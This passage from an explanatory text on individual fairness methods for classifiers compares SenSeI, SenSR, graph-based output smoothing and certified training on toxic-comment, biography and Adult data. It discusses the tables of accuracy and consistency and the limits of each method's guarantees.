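The penalty R(h) is the largest average difference in output that a search can produce by moving records an average fair distance of at most ε. It doesn't use the labels. The engineer sets ρ to decide how much accuracy to give up for consistency. This choice is harder with SenSR because it combines the two goals in one loss.

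Yurochkin and Sun tested SenSeI on two text tasks, using vectors from BERT. In the first, a classifier flagged toxic comments. They put each of 50 identity words, such as "gay" or "straight", into the same comment and counted it as consistent only if all 50 versions got the same class. In the second, a classifier predicted occupations from online biographies, and they tested consistency by swapping the gender pronouns. They also tried counterfactual logit pairing, a simpler method that swaps listed words at random during training and penalises any difference in output.

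| Method | Toxic comments: balanced accuracy | Toxic comments: consistency | Biographies: balanced accuracy | Biographies: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.807 | 0.621 | 0.842 | 0.942 |
| Random word swaps | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.841 | 0.974 |
| SenSR | 0.794 | 0.729 | 0.842 | 0.976 |
| SenSeI | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.843 | 0.977 |

On the biographies, consistency improved without lowering accuracy. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender may even help by keeping the classifier from relying on accidental links between gender and occupation. The average gap between men and women also fell, from 0.080 to 0.054.

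The toxic comments were much harder. Even with SenSeI, 23% of them changed class for at least one identity word. The three fair methods are also hard to rank on this task because their consistency scores have margins of more than 0.04. Each training run used a random 25 of the 50 words, so the test included words that the methods had not seen.

On Adult, SenSeI with a strong penalty (ρ = 40) reached a spouse consistency of .945, slightly better than SenSR, and cut the largest gender gap from .216 to .053. But its balanced accuracy was 76.8%, six points below the baseline.

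### Correcting the outputs of an existing model

All these methods need a new round of training. Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, leave the model alone and adjust its outputs. They draw a graph that connects people who are close under the fair metric, with a weight Wᵢⱼ that is larger for closer pairs and zero beyond a chosen distance. If the original outputs are ŷᵢ, the new outputs fᵢ minimise

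Σ (fᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + (λ/2) Σ Wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs and λ now sets the amount of smoothing. For two people connected only to each other, the result is simple. Their average stays the same and the difference between them shrinks by a factor of 1 + 2λW. If the model gave them probabilities of 0.70 and 0.40 and λW = 2, the difference falls from 0.30 to 0.06, and the new probabilities are 0.58 and 0.52. With a cut-off of one half, both now get a yes.

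Smoothing enforces fairness only between people who are close. Petersen and colleagues compared it with enforcing the Lipschitz inequality for every pair when scoring words and names for sentiment. The 757 words and names form about 286,000 pairs, and the full method took seven minutes, while smoothing took less than a tenth of a second. At a strict setting, the full method's accuracy was 89.4%. Smoothing kept 95% accuracy and still satisfied the inequality for every pair of names. Almost all the pairs that violated it were far apart, where a difference in sentiment is usually harmless.

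They then repeated the two text experiments:

| Method | Toxic comments: balanced accuracy | Toxic comments: consistency | Biographies: balanced accuracy | Biographies: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 0.809 | 0.614 | 0.846 | 0.942 |
| SenSeI | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.843 | 0.977 |
| Smoothing | 0.803 | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.986 |
| Smoothing, normalised | 0.803 | 0.844 | 0.834 | 0.988 |

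Smoothing was more consistent than SenSeI on both tasks and more accurate on the toxic comments. But Petersen and colleagues warn that the two are not directly comparable, because smoothing needs a whole set of unlabelled test cases at once, while a trained classifier can handle each case separately. For a new applicant, they keep everyone else's output fixed and update only the new applicant's, so the result depends partly on who else has applied.

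The plain version also smooths more strongly where there are many similar people, so people with unusual records get less protection. The normalised version smooths equally in sparse and crowded regions. In the sentiment test, the plain version made the names' scores more alike overall, but the normalised version left a smaller race gap, possibly because the plain version did too little to smooth the scores of a small group of names.

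Zhao and Ng build similar smoothing into training by penalizing the gap between a person's prediction and the weighted average prediction for similar people. The gap also gives each person a score, which shows who may have been treated inconsistently. But the score can miss some cases. Someone with a prediction of 0.5 and two equally close neighbours at 0.2 and 0.8 has a gap of zero, even though both neighbours got very different predictions. Someone with no neighbours also has a gap of zero, so Zhao and Ng recommend reporting how many people have no neighbours in the graph.

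### What the guarantees leave out

These methods still require someone to choose the metric. In these tests, SenSR, BuDRO and SenSeI used essentially the same protected subspace as projection, so leaving something important out of the subspace undermines them too. Yurochkin and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss on the training data is close to the worst-case loss in the population, but their bound includes a term for errors in the metric. More data from the same source do not reduce this term unless they also improve the metric. The term also grows as the budget ε shrinks, and cutting ε to a hundredth multiplies the term by ten. Recent work, including *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025), connects this kind of training with causal models.

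Someone also has to choose how far the search may go, which is the radius within which people count as similar. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) argues that most research improves how distance is measured but leaves this radius vague, so different evaluations of fairness don't agree.

The guarantees also concern averages. If a comparable change raises the loss by 3 for one person in a thousand and leaves everyone else's unchanged, the average rises by only 0.003. For SenSeI, Yurochkin and Sun prove that if the penalty R(h) is at most δ, the share of people whose output can change by τ or more within a fair distance of ε is at most δ/τ. With δ = 0.01, up to 10% of people could see a change of 0.1 or more, and up to 2% could see a change of 0.5 or more.

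Limiting only the average move is stricter in another way, because the search can move a few people further than ε by moving the others less. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) shows that limiting each person's move instead recovers the original definition. A classifier is individually fair with constant L exactly when moving every person by at most ρ changes the outputs by at most Lρ.

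The theory also assumes that at least one classifier that training can reach is both fair and accurate. On the recidivism data, SenSR raised a neural network's gender consistency from .841 to .977, but accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.2%.

Finally, a classifier trained for consistency is not exactly blind to gender and race. On Adult, gender-and-race consistency was .984 with SenSR and .957 with BuDRO, against 1.00 with projection. In a test set of about 9,000 people, the predicted class would still depend on recorded gender or race for roughly 145 people with SenSR and 390 with BuDRO. That is a serious problem for a lender who must never let race change a decision.

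### Using both

An engineer can restore blindness by projecting the records first and then training for consistency on what remains. Projection guarantees that gender and race as recorded have no effect, and the search or penalty keeps the classifier smooth in the other directions. In principle, projecting first has no extra downside, because any classifier that is completely blind to the protected subspace depends only on the projected record. Projection therefore removes only information that a perfectly trained SenSR model would not use.

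The effect of projection on accuracy depends on the model. On Adult, projection alone barely changed the neural network's accuracy but clearly lowered that of the boosted trees. Deleting only part of the protected information may also make a classifier less consistent, as spouse consistency fell when Mukherjee and colleagues dropped only the gender column.

Zhao and Ng use both projection and consistency training, and their penalty reduced the differences that projection had left. Nobody seems to have compared the combination with consistency training alone on the same data, reporting spouse consistency and accuracy for each. For neural networks, I expect the combination to score higher on gender-and-race consistency and about the same on spouse consistency and accuracy.

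### Certified methods

A certificate is a proof that a finished classifier has no violations of a stated kind for any possible input. Such proofs are hard to get. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) cites an earlier attempt to verify 25 existing classifiers. The software proved none of them fair. It proved 19 unfair and ran out of time or gave no answer on the other 6. (This is Jun Sun, not the Yuekai Sun who co-wrote SenSR.) The two-step encoder method described earlier produces certificates, but only for a small region around each person.

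Zhang and Sun try to make the network fair from the start and keep it that way:

1. Begin with a network that verification software can prove fair. This is easy when accuracy doesn't matter, since a network that gives everyone the same answer will do.
2. During training, replace each person's protected attribute with a random other value with some fixed probability.
3. Choose that probability so that, on average, the updates don't favour one value of the attribute over another.

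The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the proof assumes each update is small enough for a linear approximation and balances the updates only in expectation. A real training run could therefore drift away from exact fairness.

The bigger limitation is that they certify a weak property. Zhang and Sun call a network individually fair if changing only the protected attribute never changes the output. Deleting the gender column achieves that for gender without special training, and projection achieves more. A network with this certificate could still put the husband and wife versions of every record in different classes, unless someone had also listed relationship status as a protected attribute.
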